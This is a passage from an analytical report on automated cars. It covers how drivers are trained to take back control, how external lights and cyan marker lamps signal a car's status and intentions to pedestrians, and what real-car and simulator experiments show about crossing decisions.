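Whether a fast response helps depends on what the car does in the meantime. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 27 metres in the 0.8 seconds that training saved in the KAP study. If there are roadworks ahead and the car won't steer round them, responding that much sooner gives the driver more room to brake or change lanes. But in the Nottingham study the car kept driving itself throughout the warning, so a driver who spent half a minute checking her mirrors was no worse off.

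A slower response isn't always more careful. After resuming control, CHAT drivers began their lane change 4.3 seconds after their last mirror check, compared with 2.2 seconds for the manual group. Shaw and colleagues interpret the longer pause as caution, but it also meant the drivers were acting on older information. In 4.3 seconds, a car approaching at a relative speed of 10 m/s gets 43 metres closer. The CHAT drivers checked their mirrors more often during the lane change, which reduces this danger.

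A better test would record whether the driver had noticed the relevant vehicles by the time she took control, and how much room she then left them. The Nottingham study tested the first of these with a single tailgating car.

### From the simulator to the road

A real request may leave drivers much less time than the Nottingham experiment did, since the UN rules allow a minimum-risk manoeuvre to begin after 10 seconds (Section 3). CHAT drivers took an average of 9.1 seconds to finish with their other task, which would leave less than a second to check the mirrors and blind spot and assess the situation. They would probably hurry with only 10 seconds, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the routine they could complete. CHAT therefore seems best suited to planned takeovers, such as at a motorway exit, where the car can give plenty of warning.

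Planned takeovers also happen often, so they should give drivers regular practice, but this practice may have mixed effects. In an earlier Nottingham study, drivers "commuted" in a Level 3 simulator every day for a week, and their control of the car just after the takeover improved. But each day they carried on with their own tasks for longer after the request and made less effort to check their surroundings. Most mirror checks reveal no danger, so drivers can easily conclude that the checks are unnecessary. Everyday takeovers may improve drivers' control of the car but weaken their habit of looking around, which CHAT improves most and which they will need when something is wrong.

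Drivers in a simulator also expect something to happen. A participant in the KAP study faced four takeovers in one session, soon after training for them. An owner might use her car for months before an urgent request comes, and would then face real danger. Nobody in the Nottingham or KAP studies took a second test weeks later, and the delay in the Tsukuba study was only a week.

Research in real cars partly checks simulator results. *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology* (Manser, Noble and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulator study in Texas and a test-track study in Virginia, both on driver assistance that the driver has to supervise. In the track study, drivers learned about the functions from either an electronic copy of the relevant part of the owner's manual or an interactive multimedia module. Cameras in the car recorded where they looked.

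Manser and colleagues conclude from both studies that the type of training matters more for mental load and visual scanning than for short-term driving performance. This matches the Nottingham results, where training changed what drivers looked at but not how they drove. In the track study, when younger drivers did other tasks, their glances away from the road lasted about half a second longer on average with the assistance on. A car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres in half a second. Training has to overcome this tendency, and a test track can't show whether it does on an ordinary journey, when no researcher is watching.

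Researchers could find out whether the effects of training last by following trained and untrained owners for a year. They could record whether drivers still checked their mirrors before taking control in each planned takeover. Because planned takeovers are much more common than crashes, such a study would need far fewer drivers than one that counted crashes. It would provide little evidence about emergencies, but if drivers had stopped checking their mirrors in planned takeovers after three months, there would be little reason to expect them to do so in an emergency.

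### Who would teach it

Shaw and colleagues interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors in Britain, and most thought such training unnecessary because ordinary lessons were enough. One reasoned that anyone who can drive "a full car" can drive "half a car". They thought learning the automated functions meant learning to operate the controls, which the manufacturer or dealer should demonstrate. But the instructors knew little about what automated cars could do, so they would need training before they could teach it.

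A dealer can demonstrate the functions in the customer's own car, just before she starts using them. But dealers have a reason to present a car's automation favourably, and a demonstration at the time of sale doesn't reach the buyer's family or anyone who later buys the car privately. People also differ in how they like to learn. Manser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which younger drivers tended to prefer online videos or game-like practice, while older drivers preferred an instructor.

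Licensing bodies could make training compulsory. Some interviewees in Britain suggested separate licences for different levels of automation, or a probationary period before a driver moves up a level. An examiner could easily check a routine such as CHAT during a planned takeover, because mirror checks are visible, but could hardly stage a dangerous surprise on a public road. A new test would also take a long time to reach most drivers. Britain has about 40 million licence holders. If, for illustration, a million people passed the new test each year, only 10 million would have passed it after ten years. Reaching the rest sooner would mean retesting existing licence holders or requiring them to take a course before they use the automation.

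Authorities have so far relied mainly on guidance. According to Wang and colleagues, there is no widely agreed standard for training users of driving automation. They report that 2025 guidelines from China's Ministry of Public Security require carmakers to provide training for Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators recommends updating driver education and instructor training. Britain's Department for Transport has suggested demonstrations at the point of sale, online courses, simulators and in-car training modules.

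A tutor built into the car could reach drivers whom dealers and driving tests miss. It could start with a single assistance function on a quiet motorway and, like the instructors' probationary period, make Level 3 available only after the driver had completed several planned takeovers well. Before each exit, it could prompt her to check and assess while the automation was still driving, as Shaw and colleagues propose for the car's display. If the driver-monitoring camera detected that she hadn't looked at the mirrors, the tutor could repeat the lesson.

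Such a tutor would have weaknesses. A camera can detect that a driver looked in a mirror but not whether she noticed the lorry in it. She might also depend on the prompts and forget the checks if a sudden request left no time for prompting. The manufacturer would be setting and marking the test for its own product, and would have an interest in passing customers so that they could use the functions they had paid for. A licensing body could reduce this conflict by specifying what drivers must be able to do before the car makes each function available, and by checking the results on a sample of owners.

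## What a vehicle's external lights can tell people outside

Drivers can take a course before they use an automated car, but pedestrians may first encounter one at the kerb, without instructions. They have to use the car's movement and any external signals to judge whether they can cross. These signals, which engineers call external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), can be lights, displays or sounds. Many designs use a light strip, a band of lamps.

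### What the car's movement already shows

interACT, an EU research project on automated vehicles in mixed traffic, began by observing how people deal with each other on the roads of Germany, Greece and Britain. Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues, in *Testing external HMI designs for automated vehicles*, report that people communicated mainly through movement, for example by slowing down or leaving a larger gap. They used gestures in ambiguous situations at low speed.

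Braking has an advantage over any lamp as a signal that a car is giving way, because it also slows the car. A lamp can signal that the car is yielding even if the car drives on.

But gentle braking is hard to see. A car that stops from 30 km/h over 45 metres decelerates at an average of 0.8 m/s², so after one second it is still travelling at about 27 km/h. Stopping over 18 metres takes 1.9 m/s², which is easier to notice but gives the pedestrian less time. Designers can avoid this trade-off by making the car brake hard at first and gently later. In a virtual-reality study at the Technical University of Munich, pedestrians crossed sooner in front of a car that did this. The researchers also exaggerated the dip of the car's nose under braking, but participants disliked it when the dip didn't match the car's behaviour.

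Slowing down also doesn't show why the car is slowing. It may be about to park, turn, or stop for somebody further along. A human driver can make the reason clear with a wave. interACT's partners wanted external signals to serve the same purpose, and agreed to use them only when a situation calls for some interaction.

### Four kinds of message

The messages differ in how much the car has to get right before it sends them.

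| Message | Example | What the car must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The automated system is driving | Whether the system is on |
| Perception | The car has detected you | Who is there, and where |
| Intention | The car will give way, or is about to move off | Its own next manoeuvre |
| Instruction | Cross now | What everyone else on the road will do |

Instructions to people outside the vehicle are controversial. *Evaluating Highly Automated Trucks as Signaling Lights* (Colley, Mytilineos and colleagues, 2020) cites a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that favours messages about the vehicle's intention, such as "stopping", over commands such as "cross", to avoid liability problems. "Cross" implies that the whole road is safe, whereas "stopping" describes only one car, so its manufacturer can make sure that the message is true.

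On a two-way street, a car shouldn't signal people to cross unless it has checked the other lane. Colley and colleagues assumed sensors with a range of 300 metres. An oncoming car at 50 km/h takes about 22 seconds to cover that distance, which is long enough for almost anyone to cross two lanes, but a car speeding at 80 km/h takes less than 14. The range also helps only where the view is clear, because a bend or a parked van can hide a cyclist who is much closer.

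An instruction also makes part of the pedestrian's decision for them. In the same study, 20 people in virtual reality had to walk past a delivery truck that was blocking part of the road. They rated their control over the situation at 5.6 out of 7 without a signal, 4.3 when the truck displayed an arrow and 4.5 when it projected a zebra crossing onto the road. They still liked the arrow best. Everyone experienced the truck without signals first, so the order may explain some of the difference, but a signal that people like may still weaken their sense of agency.

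### How a perception strip follows a person

A perception strip shows a pedestrian that the car has detected her by lighting up on the side where she is standing. The strip in interACT runs all the way round the car. A simple version could work like this:

1. The car's sensors pick up an object. Software classifies it as a pedestrian and estimates her position.
2. The software draws a line from the centre of the car to the pedestrian and calculates where the line crosses the strip.
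3. It switches on the lamps around that point.
4. Many times a second, it matches new sensor data to the same person and recalculates the line, so the lit section moves when she or the car moves.
5. When the software stops tracking her, the section goes dark.

Suppose the car is 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, and a pedestrian is on the kerb, 12 metres ahead of the car's centre and 4 metres to the right. A line from the car's centre to her points arctan(4 ÷ 12), or about 18°, to the right of straight ahead. The front of the car is 2.4 metres from its centre, so the line crosses it 2.4 × 4 ÷ 12 = 0.8 metres to the right of the middle. After the car moves 6 metres forward, the angle is 34° and the line crosses the car's right side, about a metre behind the front corner. The light therefore moves along the front and round the corner as the car approaches.

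The last step is a compromise between a steady light and an accurate one. Sensors briefly lose people who pass behind a lamp post, and the strip would flicker if it went dark each time. The software can keep the light on by predicting where the person has gone, but if it did so for half a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres while showing a light for somebody its sensors had lost.

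A dark strip may mean that the car failed to detect the pedestrian, that it detected her but classified her as irrelevant, or that the strip is broken. Schieben and colleagues intend a lit section to mean that the car has detected someone and will react to her, but the light doesn't show what the car will do, such as stop or just leave her a little more room as it passes.

Scania's AXL, a prototype mining truck, has a light strip that shows which objects around it the truck has detected. Colley and colleagues tested a variant in which the lit section was green towards the front of the truck, yellow in the middle and red at the back, to suggest that walking past the front was safer. The colours add an instruction to a signal about what the truck has detected, so the objections to a "cross now" signal apply to them too.

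interACT also developed a lamp that sends light only in the direction of the detected person, so that others don't see it. This makes it clearer whom the signal is for, provided that the beam is narrow enough.

### How an intention strip works

An intention strip shows the car's next planned action, regardless of where people are. The whole strip changes at once, so everybody who can see it gets the same message. The interACT car's strip pulses at one frequency when the car is going to give way and at another when it is about to move off.

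Pedestrians have to learn what slow and fast pulses mean, because neither obviously means "after you". A BMW experiment within the project used a slow pulse for giving way and a fast one for going first. But when researchers at Leeds asked people to rate different signals, a fast-pulsing strip was among the favourites for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". A pedestrian who confused the two could walk in front of a car as it pulled away.

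The timing of the signal also matters. If the light strip starts to pulse as soon as the software decides to yield, the pedestrian learns this before she can see the car slow down, when a light is most useful. But the plan may still change, for example if the car behind is too close for gentle braking. If the strip starts to pulse only once the car is braking, the signal is less likely to be wrong but adds less to what she can already see.

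### Two pedestrians and a second car

Suppose an automated car is approaching a crossing without traffic lights on a two-lane street. Ana is waiting at the kerb, and Ben is standing a metre to her side. The car has detected Ana but not Ben. A human-driven car is approaching from the other direction in the far lane.

| Signal on the automated car | Ana's possible mistake | Ben's possible mistake |
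|---|---|---|
| Perception strip | She thinks that a car that has detected her will stop. | He thinks Ana's light is for him. |
| Directed lamp | The same | He sees the edge of Ana's beam and thinks it is for him. |
| Intention strip | She thinks that the far lane is safe too. | He thinks the car has detected him. |

Ben's mistake with the perception strip is easy to make. If he and Ana are 20 metres ahead of the car's centre, their corresponding points on the front of the car are only 12 centimetres apart (2.4 ÷ 20 × 1 metre). Even if the car had detected both of them, the two lit sections would probably merge. A directed lamp helps only at close range, because a 5° beam is more than 2 metres across at a distance of 25 metres. If it were aimed at Ana, Ben would see it too.

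With the intention strip, Ben's mistake may be harmless while he walks beside Ana, because the car is waiting for her. If he sets off a few seconds after her, the car may start moving once she is out of its way.

None of these signals gives Ana any information about the second car. She still has to check the far lane, and a reassuring light in the near lane may make her less likely to. The second driver may also see the pulsing strip and wonder whether it is meant for him.

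interACT's combined design uses the strip for intention and the directed lamp for perception. Ana would then know both that the car had detected her and that it planned to give way, but she would have to learn two codes, and the far lane would be no safer.

### Colour, shape and brightness

Most colours already have a meaning on the road. According to Infobae's *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz* (2026), the American regulator NHTSA chose cyan for automated driving because red is used for brake lights, amber for indicators, white for headlights, and flashing blue or red for emergency vehicles. Cyan, or turquoise, lies between blue and green. Red and green are also used in traffic lights, so a green light on a car could mean either that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going.

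Colour alone is a poor signal for some people. About one man in 12 of European descent has some form of red-green colour blindness. In the most severe forms, one shade of blue-green looks grey or white, so a turquoise lamp could look like an ordinary white one. A signal that doesn't depend on telling two colours apart, such as one with a distinctive position or pattern, would help these people.

Symbols can be ambiguous even when people see them clearly. An arrow on a truck may show which way to walk or which way the truck is about to go. Colley and colleagues found that nobody interpreted it the second way, but they had explained every signal beforehand, and people in the street wouldn't get that explanation. They also cite earlier studies in which text was the least ambiguous kind of signal. But young children and people who don't know the language can't read it, and it has to be large.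 A comfortable letter size on a screen fills a third of a degree of the reader's view. At 20 metres, a letter has to be about 12 centimetres high to fill the same angle.

In *An overview of standards and evaluation criteria*, Souman, van Weperen and van Dam (2021) found few standards for external vehicle signals. Text size was an exception, but its standard was written for computer displays, and they thought the letters it specified might be much larger than a vehicle needs.

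Blind people can't see a vehicle's lights, so they need sound signals. In the study by Colley and colleagues, one version of the truck repeated the word "free" or "busy" every three seconds, leaving gaps so that people could hear the traffic. Noise from a building site could still drown out the words.

Lamps need different brightness by day and by night. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft specification by GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, gives brightness ranges for lamps that show automated driving. The ranges are in candelas (cd), the unit of light intensity in a given direction.

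| Lamp | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 50–300 cd | 10–125 cd |
| Rear | 20–120 cd | 4–42 cd |

A lamp bright enough for a sunny afternoon could dazzle people after dark. Even in daytime, the maximum for a turquoise lamp is 300 cd, below the 400 cd minimum for the white daytime running lamps on the front of a car. GTB raised this difference in a later paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. A turquoise lamp beside a brighter white one may be hard to spot in strong sunlight.

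A light code works only if every manufacturer uses it. If a slow pulse meant "giving way" on one make and "about to move" on another, a pedestrian who had learned the first code would be worse off than one who had learned neither. Infobae reports that companies tried out their own text signs, sounds and lights for years, and no common standard emerged.

### Turquoise lamps for automated driving

Standardisation has gone furthest with the simplest of the four messages, that the automated system is driving. A marker lamp showing this helps a police officer who sees a driver reading at the wheel judge whether it is legal. It doesn't show a pedestrian whether the car has detected her or will stop. DonanımHaber's *Otomobillere yeni ışık geliyor* stresses that the lamps proposed in the United States give the car no right of way, and that pedestrians shouldn't treat them as a signal to cross or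 a guarantee of safety.

SAE International first issued a recommendation on marker lamps for automated driving systems, J3134, in May 2019. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), covers how the lamps should perform, where they should go and when they should switch on. The recommendation is voluntary, so manufacturers can still fit the lamps only where the law allows them.

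California and Nevada gave Mercedes-Benz the first permits for turquoise lamps in 2023. According to Mercedes-Benz, the Californian permit covered tests on freeways, while the Nevada permit allowed the lamps on production cars with its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, from the 2026 model year. Mercedes-Benz (2023) noted that the United States, China and the UN rules all lacked a general framework for such lamps at the time. The company tested them on five cars in California until 2025 to see how other drivers reacted. It has since dropped Drive Pilot (Section 1), so there may be no production cars for the Nevada permit to cover.

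American federal law forbids extra lamps only if they make the required lamps less effective, according to a post by Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed specific rules for marker lamps. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes them as "if equipped" rules: manufacturers wouldn't have to fit the lamps, but any they fitted would have to meet the standard. A car would have one or two cyan lamps on the front, the rear and each side, four to eight in all. They would shine steadily, and switch on and off with the automated system. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* adds that they would have to be at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and no brighter than the parking lights.

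NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80 percent of drivers wanted a lamp to identify automated vehicles. That does not show that they would use the information well. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that one of the first public comments warned that drivers might cut in front of an automated car if they expected it to yield.

Driverless taxi operators such as Waymo, Zoox and Nuro could adopt the cyan lamps if the rule becomes final, but wouldn't have to. People outside would learn less from a lamp on a taxi with distinctive roof sensors and nobody at the wheel than from one on a private car that a person drives part of the time. Driverless trucks have a separate signal for breakdowns. Land Line reports that another federal agency has allowed them to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on the hard shoulder.

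#### The UN draft

A UN task force is drafting an international regulation on marker lamps for automated driving systems. In October 2025, according to TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), the experts from France and Japan supported lamps visible from every side, for pedestrians, other road users and the police. Japan wanted the rules ready by mid-2026, together with the UN regulation on automated driving.

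The work took longer than that. In April 2026 the carmakers' international association, OICA, submitted objections, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. OICA argued that nobody had demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads, that vandals or cargo thieves could use the lamps to identify automated vehicles, and that people could fake the signal. Faking is a real concern for Level 3, because a driver could buy a turquoise lamp and appear to be allowed to text at the wheel. The risk from vandals and thieves depends on the vehicle, since a branded driverless taxi is easy to identify even without a lamp. Carmakers have an interest in avoiding a compulsory part, but that doesn't answer their point about the missing evidence.

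The task force presented its first draft in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting the UN's forum on traffic rules. The chair asked for an official document for the next session. A September version from GTB had left several questions open, including whether the lamps could go on the roof.

Under the draft, each country would decide whether cars may use the lamps. The lamps would switch on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. A car's lamps could therefore switch off at a border while the car was still driving itself, and a visitor from a country that requires them might wrongly assume that a person was driving.

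The marker lamp could also conflict with the light strips described above. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) records a proposal that the lamps must not flash or change brightness, except to dim at night. interACT's strip is also cyan, but it pulses when the car is giving way or about to move. If both became common, pedestrians would have to know that in this colour a steady light means "automated", a pulsing light signals a manoeuvre, and a short lit section means "detected". Using a different colour for the strip would avoid this, but few other colours are available.

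#### China's blue lights

In China, many cars had small blue exterior lights that came on during assisted driving before the rules for such lights were settled. Nearly all of these cars were only Level 2. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that some drivers mistakenly believed the manufacturer became responsible when the light was on. Other road users could also wrongly assume that the car needed no supervision.

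In the summer of 2026, China's industry ministry ended the use of the blue lights. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) attributes the decision to glare and to other drivers' unpredictable responses to the cars.

China is still interested in marker lamps for vehicles that drive themselves. In November it submitted a survey of 4,865 people in 26 provinces to the UN task force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 83.6 percent supported fitting the lamps to automated vehicles, but only 26.1 percent would accept a higher price for the car. The survey report also called for action against unauthorised lamps. When asked how they respond to an automated vehicle, 72.3 percent of pedestrians said they hesitate, 78.1 percent of cyclists said they would slow down, and 64 percent of drivers said they would change lanes to keep away. A pedestrian may hesitate out of sensible caution or because she doesn't know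 what the car will do, and a lamp that shows only that the car is automated can't tell her what it will do.

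## Whether external signals help people cross safely

Pedestrians must understand an external signal for it to be useful, and it makes them safer only if it leads them to cross at better moments. Most experiments measure how soon people step into the road and treat a shorter time as a success. But people who step out sooner usually do so while the car is moving faster and there is less evidence that it will stop.

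### What people think the signals mean

In *Survey on eHMI concepts*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019) showed people recruited online 28 images, videos and patent drawings of signals that companies had proposed. The 1,466 respondents whose answers they analysed generally rated designs with text as clearer than designs without. A zebra crossing projected onto the road also did well, but light-based signals did relatively badly. Some respondents mistook designs without text for sensors. Respondents from English-speaking countries found the English text clearer than other respondents did, though both groups preferred text.

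This comparison was unfair to some designs, because some companies had made polished videos and others had only filed patent sketches. In a second survey, the researchers therefore added different displays to the same photo of an approaching car. The table shows how many of the 1,319 respondents said they would feel safe crossing in front of the car with each display.

| Display | Green | White | Red |
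|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | 86% | 81% | 64% |
| "Will stop" | 70% | 66% | 57% |
| No text | 25% | 15% | 20% |

Words mattered much more than colour. Even in red, "Walk" persuaded more than twice as many people to cross as a plain green display did. About a quarter of respondents weren't sure what to do when there was no text, and some couldn't tell whether the colour applied to them or to the car.

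The display that made the most respondents feel safe to cross was an instruction, which is the hardest kind of message for a car to get right (Section 8). When the displays were green, the share who felt safe was 16 percentage points lower for "Will stop", which describes only the car. Between 17 and 20 percent of respondents felt safe to cross even when the display read "Don't walk" or "Won't stop". Some of them may have answered carelessly, although Bazilinskyy and colleagues had removed 679 people who made too many mistakes about the colour of the displays.

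Because the survey used photos, respondents couldn't see whether a car was slowing down and had to rely on the display alone. The survey therefore can't show how much a message adds to what people would see in the street.

People without training interpret light strips on a real car in several ways. In *Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*, Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023) fitted a self-driving Jeep with interACT's slowly pulsing intention strip and its perception strip, which had a lit section 35 cm wide. The Jeep drove along a test track near Turin. The 24 participants worked for the carmaker's research centre but had no expertise in automated driving. Afterwards, the researchers asked them what they thought each strip meant, and some gave more than one answer.

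| Interpretation | Intention strip | Perception strip |
|---|---|---|
| The car has detected me | 13 | 14 |
| The car is braking, or it is safe to cross | 9 | 5 |
| Something else | 3 | 0 |
| No interpretation | 4 | 5 |

More than half of the answers about the perception strip matched its intended meaning, and one participant compared it to an eye. Fewer than a third of the answers about the intention strip mentioned braking or crossing. Someone who thinks an intention strip means "detected" may still cross, assuming that a car that has detected her will stop.

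People can also miss a signal. *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), a study from the Technical University of Munich, tested an intention strip, a perception strip, and interACT's combination of an intention strip with a directed lamp. Of the 29 people interviewed, 27 had noticed each strip, but only 13 had noticed the lamp, and three took it for a camera. After the researchers explained the designs, 13 people found the intention strip the easiest to understand, 13 chose the perception strip, and three chose the combined design.

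### Intention strips and the decision to cross

The Munich participants thought they were testing GPS tracking. While they walked a set route on the university's premises, they met an electric BMW whose driver was hidden under a seat cover. The car approached at 20 km/h, and its signal came on as it began to brake 7 metres away. The table shows how long people took to step into the road after that.

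| Signal | Average time | Difference from no signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 s | |
| Perception strip | 1.71 s | 0.59 s earlier, not statistically significant |
| Intention strip with lamp | 1.54 s | 0.76 s earlier |
| Intention strip | 1.41 s | 0.89 s earlier |

People set off significantly earlier with either design that included the pulsing strip. But according to the published distances, the car stopped from 20 km/h within 3 metres, which takes about 1.1 seconds. The average participant therefore stepped out after the car had stopped, with or without a signal. The strip seems to have shortened people's hesitation in front of a stationary car, which saves time but doesn't show that they crossed more safely. Only one of the two crossing points produced usable data, and the published statistics imply that the comparison covered just 23 participants.

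*From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig in which 43 people crossed a test track in front of a van with a hidden driver. They stepped out while the van was still moving. It approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently from 27.5 metres away or harder from 20 metres, stopping 7.5 metres short of the pedestrian both times. Its light strip was off, lit steadily to show that the van was automated, or started to pulse at 27.5 metres to show that it would give way. The researchers had explained the signals and let everyone practise.

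On average, people set off 1.52 seconds after braking began when the strip pulsed, compared with 2.50 seconds when it was off. Lau and colleagues also report that people crossed earlier when the van braked late. Most of that difference arises because the researchers timed people from the start of braking, which came 0.9 seconds later in the late-braking runs. The table below measures time from when the van was 27.5 metres away in every case. It uses the published speeds and braking rates to estimate what the van was doing when the average participant set off.

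| Braking and signal | Time before setting off | Van's speed | Distance to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, strip off | 3.1 s | 11 km/h | 10 m |
| Early, strip pulsing | 2.0 s | 18 km/h | 14 m |
| Late, strip off | 2.8 s | 11 km/h | 9 m |
| Late, strip pulsing | 2.0 s | 19 km/h | 13 m |

The strip saved people about a second, but they stepped out while the van was still going much faster than it was without the strip. This does no harm if the signal is true, and the pedestrian and the van both lose less time, but a false signal is riskier because the pedestrian has had less time to check it against the van's braking.

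Seven of the 43 participants set off before the late-braking van had begun to slow, so they can only have relied on its pulsing light strip. If the van had kept going at 30 km/h, it would have reached their path in roughly 2.4 to 3.3 seconds, less than the 3.7 seconds it takes to cross the 5.2-metre street at a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s. They were following the study's instruction to cross as soon as they recognised that the van would yield, and they had learned to trust the light because the van always stopped when the strip pulsed.

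Participants also felt more in control when the strip pulsed, rating their control at 6.6 out of 9, compared with 5.7 when it was off. The van stopped the same way in both cases. Earlier information gave them more time to act, but a false signal would have made them feel just as much in control, at least until the van failed to slow.

The strip worked best when it matched the van's movement. When the strip pulsed, people's trust in the van was 5.8 out of 7 if it braked early and 5.2 if it braked late. Lau and colleagues also claim in their abstract that people trusted the van more with a pulsing strip than without one, but the difference they report isn't statistically significant.

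Two other experiments with real cars found no effect on crossing. On the track near Turin, participants turned to face the Jeep when it was about 10, 15 or 20 metres away, and raised an arm when they felt safe to cross. Neither strip affected when they raised an arm or how quickly they noticed the Jeep braking. They rated both their safety and their confidence at about 9 out of 10 with or without a signal, which left little room for improvement.

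*Allusion 2* (Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues, 2023), a Virginia Tech report, describes a study that used two cars with hidden drivers. A light bar on each car shone steadily while the car was driving and flashed from the outside inwards when it was about to stop. The 40 participants, who had not been trained in the signals, met the cars at junctions and in the middle of a block. They were as willing to cross when the lights were off as when they were on.

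### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments differ in what participants knew, how fast the cars approached and how people showed that they would cross.

| Test site | Signals explained first | Approach speed | How people responded | Effect of the intention signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | No | 20 km/h | Walked across | 0.9 s earlier |
| Braunschweig | Yes | 30 km/h | Walked across | 1.0 s earlier |
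| Near Turin | No | Up to 13 km/h | Raised an arm | None found |
| Virginia | No | Up to 16 or 56 km/h | Stepped into a marked box | None found |

Training explains part of the disagreement. An earlier interACT experiment in BMW's pedestrian simulator found no difference between the signals when people had no explanation, but people who had learned what the signals meant crossed sooner with the intention strip. The Munich participants had no explanation either, but they still crossed sooner. Each of them met the car 12 times and it always stopped, so they may have worked out what the signal meant. *Go Ahead, Please!* acknowledges that they could also have crossed just because they had learned that the car stops, although this wouldn't explain the difference between runs with and without a signal, because the runs were in random order.

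How fast people learn depends on the signal. Lau and colleagues cite a study in which people understood a light strip after at most three encounters. In a Virginia study, only 65 percent of participants could explain both light patterns after 11 trials. An earlier experiment by the same team used three patterns, and little more than half of the participants ever understood them all. Some people in the later study took the flashing to mean the opposite of what was intended, because a flashing light at a railway crossing means a train is coming.

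The way researchers measure crossing decisions can also hide an effect. Participants in Virginia stepped into a box beside the road when they would have crossed, and Rossi-Alvarez and colleagues counted them as willing to cross if they did so at least once during a trial. Since the cars stopped for three seconds, a cautious participant could wait for the car to stop and still count as willing. A light that led people to cross a second earlier, as in Braunschweig, would not have changed this measure.

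Near Turin, the Jeep may have been moving too slowly for a signal to matter. At 13 km/h, it needed 5.5 seconds to cover 20 metres, which is long enough for most people to cross a narrow road even if the Jeep didn't yield. Most participants who first looked when it was 20 metres away raised an arm before it had started to brake. Horn and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect because each comparison included only 17 to 21 people.

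The timing of the light also matters. In Munich and Virginia, it came on as the car began to brake, so people could soon have told from the car's movement what it would do. Asked what had kept them informed about the car's next action, 16 Munich participants mentioned its braking and 11 mentioned the signals. The Virginia participants also said they relied mainly on speed and distance.

Finally, people on the street in Virginia often found that sunlight washed out the white light bar, and they could read it only when the car was almost in front of them. People looking at a picture on a screen don't have this problem, which is another reason to treat survey results as a measure of how clear a message is once somebody can see it.

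### What perception signals add

There is less evidence for perception signals than for intention signals. In Munich the perception strip seemed to save 0.6 seconds, but this could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of strip could also have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that one works better. The researchers suggest that people needed extra time to infer from "the car has detected me" that "the car will stop".

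People can see a perception strip well, despite its small size. Near Turin, participants who looked up when the Jeep was about 15 or 20 metres away noticed the short moving section from further off than the full strip. Horn and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that movement against the dark part of the strip made the light stand out. The full strip's slow pulse may also have made people notice it later, because it fades almost to nothing during each 2.5-second cycle, in which time the Jeep travels up to 9 metres.

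A light that follows pedestrians across the road may also hold their attention for too long. Lau and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Faas and others with a real car, in which people took longer to cross when the car signalled its automation status, its intention and its detection of them together. In interviews, some said the detection signal, which followed them, drew too much of their attention.

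Reassuring people would be a benefit in itself, but the evidence that external signals do so is mixed. According to *Go Ahead, Please!*, an interACT summary of a trial near Turin suggested that people could feel more confident and comfortable with the perception strip than with no signal. Horn and colleagues, who seem to have analysed the same trial, found no significant difference in confidence or perceived safety.

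The Munich participants rated both strips similarly for usefulness and for how confident they felt during the encounter. Eight of them praised the perception strip for showing where the car had detected them, while six criticised it as hard to notice. Some people may therefore want to know that a car has detected them even if this doesn't change when they cross. A perception signal could still prevent accidents if a dark strip made people wait, but none of these experiments included the more dangerous case, in which the car fails to detect someone.

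### Two cars at once

Section 8 described a pedestrian who trusts the near car's signal and overlooks a second car. The Virginia study is the only one of these experiments to test signals with more than one car, and its participants found it hard to watch two at once. They concentrated on the car that was nearer or more likely to be in their way and mostly stopped trying to watch the other.

Pedestrians first have to decide which car matters, based on its position and speed, and only then have a reason to look at its light. This is a sensible way to divide their attention, but it limits what any signal can achieve. At a busy junction with four or five cars, they would probably read even fewer of the signals. Some participants also worried that flashing lights might distract them from a more dangerous vehicle.

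Differences between the two cars caused further confusion. One light bar could be white or amber, and the other was always white. When the colours differed, some people thought the cars were signalling different actions. Participants preferred amber because it was easier to see, but some weren't sure whether it was a warning not to cross. Participants wanted every manufacturer to use the same signals.

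The nine police officers among the participants also looked at a turquoise light, and almost all called it green. Most liked that it differed from the colours on emergency vehicles, but a few feared that pedestrians would take it to mean "go". The group is small, but its reaction is relevant to the proposals for turquoise marker lamps (Section 8).

The steady light in Braunschweig, which had the same meaning as a marker lamp, did not help people cross. They set off no sooner than with the strip off, and rated the van's behaviour as slightly less safe, at 4.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9. Lau and colleagues suggest that people were waiting for the strip to pulse, as they had learned to expect. If so, the result may not apply to a marker lamp that never pulses. But it does show that once people know a code, they also interpret the absence of a signal. A car that stops without pulsing may then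 seem less trustworthy than one with no lights.

### When the signal is wrong

In all the experiments with real cars, the car stopped whenever its light signalled that it would. Researchers can't ethically send a real car at somebody with a false signal, so they have to study false signals in a simulator. Kaleefathullah (2020) did this with 60 people at the University of Leeds for a Delft University of Technology master's thesis, *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* Participants walked across a projected street, 4.2 metres wide, in front of a simulated car approaching at 48 km/h.

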